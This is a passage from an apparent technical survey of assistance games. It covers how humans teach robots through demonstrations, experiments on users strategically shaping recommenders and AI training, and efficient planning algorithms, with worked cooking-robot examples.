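In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a larger problem, in which computing the person's exact best response would take too long. A simulated person steers a robot around a grid while the robot watches. The robot then starts from a random square and moves on its own. The reward for being on a square is a weighted sum of features, each of which is strongest at one known point and fades with distance. The reward parameter $\theta$ is the list of weights.

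The expert demonstrator collects as much reward as she can. The other demonstrator, whom they call instructive, picks the path $\tau$ that maximises

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the total that the robot would expect from someone with her $\theta$. The first term is her reward. The second is a penalty for a path that would mislead the robot, and $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to avoid misleading it. When $\eta = 0$, she maximizes only her reward, as the expert does.

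In one of the paper's examples, two areas of the grid have high rewards. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is and little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas, which gives the robot a much better estimate of the rewards across the grid.

They compared the two demonstrators on 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, with either 3 or 10 features. The robot always ran maximum-entropy IRL. Their main measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate of $\theta$ instead of the true value. Instructive demonstrations led to significantly lower regret, and to better estimates of the reward function on two other measures. The advantage on those two measures was larger with 3 features than with 10, which they took as a sign that a reward function with fewer features is easier to teach.

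The robot's assumptions about noise also affected how much she could teach it. Maximum-entropy IRL has a setting, $\lambda$, which works like $\beta$. At $\lambda = 0$ the robot expects random behaviour and learns nothing. At a very high $\lambda$ it expects only the optimal path, which many reward functions share, so she can't show it which reward function is hers. Regret was lowest at intermediate values, when the robot expected a moderately noisy person.

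The robot did best by assuming some noise even though the simulated teacher chose her path deliberately. This assumption let her express differences between reward functions. A designer who expects people to teach may therefore want a lower $\beta$ than the value that best describes how often they make mistakes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn fast, even if those demonstrations earn somewhat less reward. They compare the risk of not planning for this to the risk in other software, where wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs. But their simulated teacher knows which algorithm the robot runs and can compute what it expects to see. The simulation establishes that she would gain by teaching, but evidence from real people is needed to tell whether they notice the opportunity.

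### Twelve people and two robots

Malik and colleagues made a first attempt to answer this question in 2018 with what they call a very preliminary pilot. Twelve people played the cooking game with two virtual robots, one prepared for a pedagogic human and the other running ordinary IRL. All the participants were aged 18 to 25, ten were men, and ten had a technical background.

The game lasted two turns, too few for anyone to finish a recipe without the robot's help, and the robot moved first each time. Each person played four games with each robot, with two, three, four and then five possible recipes to vary the difficulty. The experimenters told people which robot was which, describing one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching people do the task as well as they could.

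Across all the games, people made the right meal somewhat more often with the student, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The student was clearly better with five recipes, while the robots did about equally well with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve people preferred the student and nine found it easier to work with, although the labels may have influenced their opinions.

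The main measure was whether the team made the right meal, which depends on the robot as well as the person. A robot that expects teaching will do better with anyone who teaches, including someone who teaches every robot the same way. Many participants apparently did this, since they described behaving similarly with both robots. One said that with either robot she chose ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

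Malik and colleagues read these remarks as evidence that people naturally teach when they work with a learner, which seems fair. But by the change-the-plan test, the remarks count against the Q-value model, because the experimenters told people that the robot's plan had changed and people said they carried on as before. A robot could model such people with a fixed policy, as long as it was the policy of a teacher rather than of an expert cooking alone.

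The pilot is too small to give strong evidence for either side. The result for five recipes comes from twelve games with each robot. Malik and colleagues also note that two turns may have made teaching unusually easy, and that people with technical backgrounds may have understood the robots better than others would. The two robots differed in behaviour as well as in name, so any change in what people did could have had more than one cause.

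A better version would use a single robot and label it a "student" for some people and an "observer" for others. The researcher would compare the first ingredient each person chose, before the robot had responded to anything. If the share who start with tomatoes rose from one third to two thirds, about 32 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise of only ten percentage points, from 33% to 43%, would take about 370 people in each group.

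### Music listeners and their algorithm

Recommender systems are a good place to look for larger samples, since they learn from people's clicks and many people know it. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) came much closer to running the change-the-plan test. They distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user behaves the same regardless of how the algorithm works or how long it will keep making recommendations. A strategic user adapts to both to get better recommendations later. For example, she might skip a cat video she would have enjoyed because she fears that the platform will show her only cats afterward.

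Cen and colleagues built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs, and asked people to use it for two five-minute sessions. The player picked songs at random, regardless of what anyone clicked, so the researchers could attribute any systematic difference in behaviour to what they had told people.

At the start, they told some people that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and told a third nothing new. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657.

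People who expected personal recommendations used the player about 40% more. On average they gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the other controls. They also spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues suggest that they went through songs quickly to give the algorithm more data, instead of enjoying the ones they liked.

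People's beliefs about the algorithm also affected their behavior. Those who thought it tracked likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought it tracked listening time. The group given no new information fell about halfway between. Cen and colleagues expected the listening-time group to exaggerate their preferences by staying longer on songs they wanted more of and moving past the rest faster. The data showed signs of this, but they were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

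The first result is the better evidence that people look ahead. Both groups heard songs from the same pool and had the same buttons, and the main difference between them was what would happen later. An IRL system with a fixed-policy model would infer the wrong tastes for at least one group, because it would have to assume that the same tastes lead to the same number of likes in both.

The test is imperfect because the instructions changed more than the robot's plan. One group thought it was trying out a music discovery service and would get to judge the results, while the other was helping with a general study that ended in a survey. The first may simply have sounded more interesting. Cen and colleagues argue that people were not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since each person saw only one description and it didn't mention the other controls, which people also used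 more. But this doesn't rule out greater enthusiasm as the explanation. A third group could help separate enthusiasm from an attempt to influence the recommendations. Its members would be told that they will get personal recommendations based on a questionnaire, not on their clicks, so they would be just as involved but have no reason to click more.

The second result has another weakness. If people tailor their clicks to the algorithm to get better songs, those who expect no recommendations should have much less reason to do so. Cen and colleagues expected this pattern but did not find it. The instructions about likes and listening time had similar effects whether or not people expected recommendations. Those in the general study may have wanted its results to be accurate, or they may have taken a remark about what the algorithm tracked as a hint about what to do. The sample may also have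 been too small, with only about 110 people for each combination of instructions.

Some differences between groups fit the idea that people act on what they stand to gain. Expecting recommendations led to 4.7 more likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, but only 1.5 more among the rest. Age made less difference than Cen and colleagues had predicted. Both age groups responded, but younger people did more fast skipping, while people over 35 used the other controls more.

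A designer can't tell from these results how many people think ahead, because each person saw only one version of each instruction and the results are averages. Cen and colleagues tried to find out by asking participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions and on average classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and the rest as unclear. The 47% is rough, because it had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question gave examples of strategic behaviour that people could simply agree with.

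The answers are more useful as descriptions of what people do. One participant hated a Blink-182 song during the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". This is the same trade as one paperclip and one staple. Others withheld a thumbs-up from songs they liked, so as not to hear too many more like them. A system that assumed a fixed policy would overestimate how much the first participant liked the song and underestimate how much the others liked theirs. The two behaviours would partly cancel out in an average, so the true amount of strategic behaviour could be larger than the averages suggest.

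This makes data hard to compare across algorithms. Suppose a platform tries a new recommender and sees more likes. Users may prefer the new recommendations, or, as Cen and colleagues point out, they may like them less and be clicking more to correct them.

Later research has mostly added to the descriptions. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users of streaming, music or social networking platforms. A majority reported being strategic about their own recommendations, and 32 had also sought out or avoided content to influence what other people would see. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) asked people and their AI "digital twins" about strategic behaviour to see whether the twins would report the same habits. Both studies depend on self-reports, which can show that people believe they think ahead but not that their clicks would change if the algorithm did.

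*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reviews earlier work on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos to shape their feeds. Their expectations came from "folk theories" of how the algorithm works, which may be wrong. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by telling people what the algorithm was tracking, which real platforms rarely do. A person may think carefully about a robot's next move and still fit the Q-value model poorly if that model assumes she knows the robot's real plan.

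Field experiments could show how people behave when no one has explained the algorithm to them, but they make it harder to isolate the cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign for a social good. The campaign changed what people did, the recommender learned from the change, and people went on using the platform more after the campaign had ended. This shows how a learner can wrongly infer a lasting preference from a passing influence on behaviour, but not whether people were thinking ahead, because the campaign acted on them directly and the recommender adapted afterwards.

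### Turning down money to train an AI

Clicking a button gives up no reward, but the woman in the office-supplies game gives up some on her own turn. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) looks for this kind of sacrifice with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10. If the other accepts, both get their shares, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who cares only about money in the current round should accept any offer above zero.

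In their first experiment, Treiman and colleagues had 213 people respond to 24 offers of between $1 and $6, half from other people and half from an AI. They told about half the participants that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. These participants refused more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the others did, but both groups accepted fair offers equally often.

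Both groups received the same offers, but they differed in what the AI would do later. People who were training the AI also had a plausible financial motive for refusing unfair offers, because the later session would pay three times as much for the same split. So a second experiment added a group who were training an AI that only other people would meet. This group also refused more unfair offers, which means self-interest can't be the whole explanation. The result is still consistent with the Q-value model, because the model allows a person to value what happens to others.

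Participants gave up very little money by refusing an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one round chosen at random, so refusing a $3 offer cost them 15 cents if that round came up, and less than a cent on average. Feeling watched could also explain the result of the first experiment. The people training the AI saw a picture of a webcam in every round, with a reminder that the offer would be used for training, and someone who feels watched may stand up for fairness without thinking about what the AI will learn. Treiman and colleagues also didn't explain how the training would work, so people had to guess what a refusal would teach the AI.

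*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same effect in five further experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people changed their choices to make the AI fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit. The researchers then invited people back to play again and told them that their choices would not train anything this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept refusing unfair offers.

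Neither model predicts the whole result. People changed their behaviour when they learned that an AI would respond to it, which a fixed policy rules out. They then kept refusing after the AI's plan changed, although under the Q-value model they no longer had a reason to. Treiman and colleagues attribute this to habit. If they are right, a person may keep acting on a robot's old plan for some time after the plan changes.

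Habit can also hide a real response to the robot's change of plan. If each person meets two robots in turn, she may carry over what she learned to do with the first to the second. Malik and colleagues varied the order of their robots, which stops carry-over from favouring one robot but not from making people behave alike with both. That could partly explain why so many of their participants said they behaved the same way with both robots. It is safer to have each person meet a robot with only one plan, or to look only at what she does with the first robot she meets.

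A person might also be following a rule of thumb. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) distinguishes intuitive changes in behaviour, driven by social norms, from deliberate ones aimed at personal gain. A person may follow a norm such as "set a good example when someone is learning" as soon as she hears that the robot is learning, without considering what it will do with the lesson. The Q-value model would then correctly assume that she responds to a learner, but it would be wrong about how she does so.

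An experimenter can use the office-supplies game to tell these apart. If $\theta$ is 0.47 and the robot can make 50 of each, as before, one of each earns 51 and two staples earn 48.76, so a woman who thinks ahead makes one of each. The experimenter then tells her that the robot can make only 46 of each, and changes nothing else. The robot would still make the mixed batch after seeing one of each, but the total would fall to 47, so she should switch to two staples. A woman who makes one of each because it seems like a good example for a learner would have no reason to switch.

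## Computing the human's actions from her Q-values

If a person's actions depend on what the robot will do next, a designer can't fix her action probabilities before planning. In the kitchen, a woman who wants soup but chooses noisily opens with bread 11% of the time if the robot will match her ingredient, and 47% of the time if it will prepare tomatoes regardless. The robot needs these percentages to choose between the two plans, but each percentage holds only under its own plan. A planner that treated her as part of the environment would have to use one number for both plans, and would misjudge at least one.

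An obvious way around this is to guess her policy, find the robot's best response, find her best response to that, and repeat. But this can get stuck. Suppose there are two turns. The robot prepares meat on the first and nothing on the second, and the woman starts with bread whichever recipe she wants. If she wants a sandwich, she can finish it with a second slice. Soup takes four units of food and the pair will prepare only three, so if she wants soup, no change in her own policy will help. The robot can't improve things alone either. It can't tell from her bread which recipe she wants, and adding tomatoes on the second turn would make the soup work but ruin the sandwich. They make the right meal half the time. Other pairs of policies would always succeed, but to reach one, both the woman and the robot have to change at once.

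### A coordinator who instructs both players

In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues solved this by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before each turn. Like both players, the coordinator sees the counter and all past actions, but it doesn't see the recipe. It can therefore give the robot a single action, but must give the woman a rule that covers every recipe, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". Bridge partners similarly agree on what each bid means before they see their cards.

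The coordinator picks a pair $(\delta, a_R)$, where $\delta: \Theta \to A_H$ assigns a human action to every reward parameter. Its problem is a POMDP because it is a single decision-maker facing one hidden quantity. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every assistance game has such a POMDP, with $|X| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states, in which the coordinator can earn as much as any pair of policies in the original game. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The robot can easily update this belief by keeping the recipes for which $\delta$ prescribes the action the human took and dropping the others.

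This takes much less computation than team problems generally require. When each team member can have a private history of observations, the planner must track all those histories, and general algorithms take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns at the start.

The drawback is the number of rules. A rule chooses one of $|A_H|$ actions for each of $|\Theta|$ goals, so the coordinator has

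$$|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$$

joint actions on every turn. The woman and the robot have four actions each (three ingredients or nothing). With two recipes that makes $4^2 \times 4 = 64$ joint actions, and with four recipes it makes $4^4 \times 4 = 1{,}024$. With ten it makes more than four million. The robot alone has four actions however many recipes there are.

Planning over several turns makes this worse, because a plan has to specify what happens after each thing the woman might do. With two turns and two recipes, the coordinator chooses among 64 options at the start and again after each of her four possible actions. That gives $64^5$ plans, or about a billion, before the planner discards any. rohinmshah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, calls the method doubly exponential, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of goals, and the running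 time of POMDP algorithms grows exponentially with the number of actions.

The coordinator also assumes that the human follows her rule without error, so a robot that computes its half of the solution this way has the right policy only for a partner who makes no mistakes.

### Working backwards from the robot's replies

In 2018, Malik and colleagues removed the need to search over all the rules the human might follow. The human knows $\theta$, so given the robot's plan, a planner can calculate her best action for each value of $\theta$.

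A POMDP planner works backwards from the last turn and stores the values $\alpha_\sigma(s)$ of each plan as it goes, one for every $s = (x, \theta)$. When the planner reaches an earlier turn, it has already worked out what the robot could do later and what that would be worth. Malik and colleagues' algorithm uses these stored values to predict the woman's behaviour:

1. Start with the plans for the end of the game, whose values are known.
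2. Build candidate plans $\sigma = (a_R, v)$ for one turn earlier, in which every reply $v(a_H)$ is one of the stored plans.
3. For each state and each reward parameter, read off the woman's Q-values from the stored plan values.
4. Turn the Q-values into a prediction of what she will do, either her best action or a noisy choice.
5. Use the prediction to calculate the candidate's own value, and store it.
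6. Discard candidates that are not the best choice under any belief, then return to step 2 for the turn before.
7. At the first turn, average each plan's values over the robot's starting belief and pick the plan with the highest average.

Step 3 uses the formula

$$Q_H(s, a_H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} \alpha_{v(a_H)}(s')\, T(s, a_H, a_R, s').$$

If she takes $a_H$, the world moves to $s'$ and the robot continues with the plan it has prepared for that action, whose value is already in storage. For a woman who always takes her best action, step 5 is

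$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a_H} Q_H(s, a_H, \sigma).$$

For a woman who chooses noisily, it is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a_H} \pi_H\big(a_H \mid Q_H(s, a_H, \sigma)\big)\, Q_H(s, a_H, \sigma).$$

The second equation has the same form as the update for a fixed policy, except that $\pi_H$ replaces the fixed probabilities $P(a_H \mid x, a_R, \theta)$. $\pi_H$ can be any rule that turns Q-values into probabilities. The Boltzmann rule is the usual choice, but Malik and colleagues also tried a model in which the human takes her best action except for an occasional random one.

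The planner avoids the circularity by evaluating one candidate plan at a time. For each candidate, it computes how the human would behave under that plan and scores the result, so it doesn't have to predict her behavior independently of the plan.

In an earlier solution, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) defined the woman's Q-value as a function of the state and the robot's current belief, and had her choose by the Boltzmann rule after seeing the robot's action. Her choice then depends on how the robot will update its belief, and the update depends on how likely she was to make that choice. Because of this circularity, they had to find a fixed point at every step, a set of choice probabilities and belief updates that are consistent with each other. In Malik and colleagues' version, the robot's plan depends on actions, not beliefs, so the belief enters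 only in step 7.

### Why her best action is also the team's

Malik and colleagues proved that the first update finds an optimal pair of policies in any assistance game. The reason is visible if one compares it with the coordinator's problem. Suppose the robot is committed to a plan $\sigma$ and has belief $b$. The coordinator would look for the rule $\delta$ with the highest average value, but

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_H\big((x,\theta), \delta(\theta), \sigma\big) = \sum_\theta b(\theta) \max_{a_H} Q_H\big((x,\theta), a_H, \sigma\big).$$

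On the left, the coordinator compares complete rules, of which there are 256 with four recipes and four actions. On the right, the planner finds the best action for each recipe separately, comparing 16 numbers in total. The two sides are equal because $\sigma$ already fixes how the robot replies to every action, so what she would do if she wanted soup has no effect on what happens when she wants a sandwich.

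She can carry out the right-hand side because she knows $\theta$. If she were unsure of her own recipe, she would have to choose one action for several values of $\theta$ at once, and the maximum could not go inside the sum. The shared reward matters because the maximum is over her own Q-values. If her reward function differed from the team's, her best action might not be the one the coordinator would have chosen for the team.

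A second theorem shows that one step of planning becomes faster by a factor of $|A_H|^{|\Theta|}$, the number of rules the planner no longer considers.

The optimality proof assumes she always takes the best action, so it doesn't apply to the noisy update. For example, suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 to her and $\beta = 2$. She takes the better one 88% of the time, for an average value of 0.881. Now suppose the robot plans a more useful reply to the worse action, which raises its value to 0.2. She will choose that action more often, and the average falls to 0.866. A robot with a noisy partner can therefore gain by planning an unhelpful reply to an action she should avoid, but Step 6 may have discarded that reply because it is never the best choice. The loss is small in this example, and a designer may not want a robot that punishes slips, but only the first update can safely be called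 optimal.

### Two recipes worked by hand

The kitchen with two turns is small enough to check. A sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and soup one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. Suppose the robot plans to start with meat and then to reply as the third column of this table shows. The last two columns give the woman's Q-values for her first action, assuming that she plays the second turn as well as possible:

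| Her first action | On the counter afterwards | The robot then prepares | Q-value if she wants a sandwich | Q-value if she wants soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Meat | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Meat, bread | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Meat, tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Two units of meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If she wants soup, she prepares tomatoes. If she wants a sandwich, she can wait, and then she and the robot each add a slice of bread. The highest Q-value is 1 for both recipes, so this plan always leads to the right meal, and no plan can do better.

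This matches the solution Malik and colleagues report, where the woman prepares tomatoes when she wants soup and waits when she wants a sandwich. They call the waiting pure signalling, since she would gain nothing by it if she were cooking alone. The robot knows she would have prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup, so it can infer from her waiting that she wants a sandwich.

But the table also has a 1 for opening with bread when the woman wants a sandwich, so bread is as good an opening as waiting. The robot adds the second slice, and she does nothing on the second turn. The convention "bread means sandwich, tomatoes mean soup" works just as well over two turns, and she doesn't have to wait at the start.

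If we change one entry in the plan, so that the robot prepares tomatoes after she prepares bread, then bread becomes a good first move when she wants soup, because she and the robot can then each add one unit of tomatoes. When she wants a sandwich, bread is now a bad first move, and she has to wait instead. The plan is still worth 1 for both recipes, so the planner gives it the same score as the original, even though preparing bread now indicates that she wants soup rather than a sandwich.

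There are many such ties. The robot has $4 \times 4^4 = 1{,}024$ plans for two turns. Of these, 224 always produce the right meal if the woman knows which plan the robot has chosen and plays her best response. In one of the 224, the robot prepares meat and then bread, whatever she does. She can complete a sandwich by adding one slice of bread on either turn, or soup by preparing tomatoes on both.

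In the smallest version of the game, then, the robot can succeed without learning anything, as long as the woman knows what it will do. But if the alternative to a sandwich were a stew of one unit of meat and three of tomatoes, the robot would have to learn from her first action which meal she wanted, because on its second turn it would have to prepare tomatoes for the stew and avoid them for the sandwich.

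Unlike bread, waiting leads to a sandwich under both of the plans above, just as tomatoes lead to soup under both. A woman who wasn't sure which plan the robot was following would be wise to wait. But the update doesn't account for this advantage, because it assumes she knows the plan.

Noise can break some of the ties. Suppose she chooses her first action by the Boltzmann rule with $\beta = 2$ and makes no mistakes on the second turn. Each of the two plans that start with meat then produces the right meal 80% of the time. A robot that starts with bread can raise this to 88% by taking nothing or bread from her as a sign that she wants a sandwich, and tomatoes or meat as a sign that she wants soup, so that two of her four actions work for each recipe. Only eight plans achieve this rate, and all eight interpret her first action the same way.

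But no level of noise can help the planner choose between conventions that differ only in which signal stands for which object. Fisac and colleagues describe a woman who can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Pressing blue for blue feels natural, but the opposite pairing is also an equilibrium. If she thinks the robot will fetch the red object when she presses blue, she will press blue whenever she wants red, and the robot will be right to fetch it. Swapping the colours leaves every Q-value the same, so the planner has no basis for preferring either pairing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left this coordination problem for later work. To solve it, the human and robot need something outside the calculation, such as prior agreement or a shared sense of which pairing is obvious.

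### How much faster the new update is

In 2018 Malik and colleagues timed both methods on a kitchen with two ingredients, so the woman and the robot had three actions each. The second column is calculated from the formula for the coordinator's joint actions:

| Possible recipes | Joint actions for the coordinator | Time with the coordinator | Time with the new update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 s | 0.07 s |
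| 3 | 81 | 395 s | 0.11 s |
| 4 | 243 | Out of memory | 0.16 s |
| 5 | 729 | Out of memory | 0.22 s |
| 6 | 2,187 | Out of memory | 0.31 s |

With three recipes, the new method was about 3,500 times as fast. The theorem predicts a factor of only $3^3 = 27$ for one step of planning. Pruning may explain much of the difference, since the planner compares plans with each other to decide which to discard, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of plans. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

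Adding ingredients increased the running time more than adding recipes did. With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the old one had not finished after two hours. The update removes the rules for the human, but the robot's plan must still include a reply to each of her actions. If the human and the robot each have $n$ actions, the robot has $n \times n^n$ plans for two turns, which is 81 with two ingredients, 1,024 with three and 15,625 with four. The number of plans still grows exponentially with the number of human actions, but no longer with the number of goals.

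### Versions for larger kitchens

For games too large to solve exactly, Malik and colleagues put the same idea into two approximate planners. Point-based value iteration looks for good plans at a sample of beliefs instead of all of them. They proved that its error is at most

$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\epsilon_B}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_B$ is the greatest distance between a belief the robot might reach and the nearest one in the sample. The bound shows that a denser sample will eventually give the right answer, but it is too loose to tell a designer when to stop. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, it permits an error of 1 until every reachable belief is within 0.0025 of a sampled one. The planner does much better than this in practice. Given an hour of computing time and five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0, and the version with the new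 update found one worth 0.9025, the maximum possible. It also reached the maximum with six and seven ingredients.

The second planner, POMCP, is a tree search that estimates the value of the robot's plans from thousands of simulated games. In the adapted version, each simulated game goes as follows:

1. Draw a reward parameter $\theta$ from the robot's belief.
2. Choose a robot action that has done well so far, or one that the search has seldom tried.
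3. Look up the current estimates of the woman's Q-values for this $\theta$ and this point in the game, and choose her action from them by the rule $\pi_H$, with a bonus for actions the search has seldom tried.
4. Play on to the end, then use the total reward to update the estimates for both players.

Early in the search, the woman's Q-values are little better than guesses, so her simulated behaviour is unrealistic. Her behaviour becomes more realistic as the estimates improve, and Malik and colleagues proved that with enough exploration the robot's estimated values converge to the true ones. The robot's part of the tree has $|A_R|$ branches at each point, whereas the coordinator's would have $|A_H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A_R|$.

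They compared this search with the standard search and with FV-POMCP, a method for teams whose members can see one another's actions. Each method used 30,000 simulated games. With two recipes and six or seven ingredients, only the adapted search solved the problem. With four recipes and four ingredients, it earned an average of 0.63, compared with 0.51 for FV-POMCP and 0.43 for the standard search, though the ranges across runs overlapped. The largest kitchen they solved had about $10^{10}$ states.

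In a second test, a scientist and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover towards rocks, and only the scientist knows which types of rock are valuable. On a 5 × 5 grid with four rocks, both of the older searches ran out of memory whenever the rover could take more than one step per turn. The adapted search found the optimal policy within two hours when the scientist and the rover could each take two steps per turn.

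### What the robot gains over ordinary IRL

Malik and colleagues used the faster planner to compare an optimal pair with an IRL pair, in which the woman chooses as though she were cooking alone and the robot plans its best response to her. With three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

Their explanation is that her actions aren't informative enough. In the two-recipe game, a woman in the IRL pair who wants a sandwich opens with meat or bread at random, and one who wants soup opens with any of the three ingredients. If the robot considers the recipes equally likely and sees bread, its belief in the sandwich rises only to

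$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6.$$

It will help with a sandwich and be wrong 40% of the time.

Some of the failures may have a cause other than confusion. The robot in this example also starts by preparing meat, and each recipe takes only one unit of meat. If the woman prepares meat too, the meal is ruined whatever the robot has learned. Part of the optimal pair's advantage may therefore come from not preparing the same ingredient twice, which requires the woman to know what the robot is about to do but not to teach it anything.

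In 2017 Fisac and colleagues found a similar gap with noisy humans, in a kitchen with four recipes where only the robot could purée tomatoes or toast bread. When $\beta$ was 5, their equilibrium pair made the right meal 97% of the time and the IRL pair 46%. When $\beta$ was 1, both pairs did badly, at 29% and 24%. A human that noisy can't send a clear signal even if she knows exactly how the robot would interpret it. In all these comparisons the robot has the right model of its partner, so they show what it could gain from the Q-value model but not what happens when that model is wrong.

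### What is still hard

Even with the exponential saving from the modified update, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) judge that planning over beliefs is still too slow for a robot to do while it works. They identify a class of games that a robot can solve in time proportional to $|\Theta| \times |A_H| \times |A_R|$, which is 64 when there are four goals and the human and robot have four actions each. In these games, the human can reveal any goal with her first action without giving up any reward.

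*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that some of the difficulty is unavoidable. It studies games in which the human acts once and the assistant replies once. With four goals and four actions for each player, there are $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ pairs of deterministic policies. The paper reduces these to $4^4 = 256$ candidates in the same way as Malik and colleagues, by pairing each assistant policy with the human's best response.

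Choosing among the assistant's policies is hard in itself. Suppose the human's actions are only signals, and each assistant action satisfies some of her possible goals. An assistant that can receive only $k$ different signals will never use more than $k$ of its actions, so it must choose the $k$ actions that together satisfy the most goals. This is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best possible result is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast method that always does so. The human's choice is easier, because once the assistant's replies are fixed, she only has to send the signal that gets her what she wants. When the game is played many times, the paper's algorithms achieve about 63% of the best possible reward in the long run, and their running time is polynomial in the number of goals and actions.

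Planners have handled far more goals by using a fixed model of the human instead of a responsive one. Laidlaw and colleagues search this way with more than $10^{400}$ possible houses. The adapted POMCP search keeps a separate set of Q-value estimates for each goal, and no computer could store that many sets.

### What the method assumes

The calculation is only as good as its picture of the woman, and it requires a lot of her:

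- **She knows $\theta$.** She knows exactly what she wants, and it doesn't change during the game.
- **She knows the robot's plan.** This includes its replies to actions she decides not to take, since she has to compare them with the one she chooses.
- **She knows the robot's belief, or can work it out.** In Malik and colleagues' algorithm, the starting belief determines which plan the robot selects. Fisac and colleagues assume that she infers the belief from the robot's behaviour, and count her errors as noise in her choices.
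- **She acts on Q-values, and the robot knows how.** The planner has to be given the rule $\pi_H$, including $\beta$ if the rule is Boltzmann.
- **She and the robot share the rest of the game.** They want the same reward, see the same state and each other's actions, and know what those actions do.

The requirement that the human know the machine's plan is probably the hardest of these to satisfy. In the experiments with the two cooking robots and the ultimatum game, people had only a rough idea of how the machine would respond to them.

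A lower $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because it models random mistakes rather than a misunderstanding of the robot's plan. Suppose the woman wants a sandwich and believes the robot will respond to bread with bread. The robot is actually following the other plan, in which it responds to bread with tomatoes, and it models her as Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$. She starts with bread. Under the robot's plan, a woman who wants soup would do this 44% of the time, and one who wants a sandwich only 10% of the time. The robot's probability that she wants soup therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.82, and it reaches for the tomatoes.

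## Reading the human's actions as signals about her goal

A human who plans around the robot may choose an action partly to inform the robot about her goal. Researchers call her pedagogic, and they call a robot pragmatic if it takes this into account when interpreting her actions. "Pragmatic" comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners get more from a sentence than its words literally mean. A literal human acts as if no robot were learning from her, and a literal robot assumes she is acting that way.

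Both robots update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they disagree about how likely each action was. The pragmatic robot's update is

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi_H(a_H \mid x, b; \theta)\, b(\theta), \qquad \pi_H(a_H \mid x, b; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(x, b, a_H; \theta)\big).$$

Her Q-value depends on what the robot will do after seeing $a_H$, and the robot's action depends on its new belief $b'$. The robot therefore has to solve the two formulas together to find a fixed point.

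The example with the blue and red buttons can be solved by hand. The woman wants either a blue or a red object, the robot considers them equally likely, and both players earn 1 if it fetches the right one. She is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$. If she expects a blue press to bring the blue object, she presses blue 88% of the time when she wants it. A robot that knows this assigns a probability of 0.88 to her wanting the blue object after a blue press, so it fetches that object, as she expected. The reverse pairing, in which a blue press brings the red object, is also a solution. In a third solution, she presses at random, so the robot learns nothing and guesses, and she has no reason to prefer either button.

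### Soup, salad and a well-timed wait

Fisac and colleagues adapted this fixed point in 2017 from research by Shafto and co-workers on how teachers choose examples and learners interpret them. In Shafto's model, the teacher aims to give the learner the right belief. In Fisac's version, the woman only wants her meal and gets no reward for informing the robot, so she teaches it only to the extent that this helps it cook.

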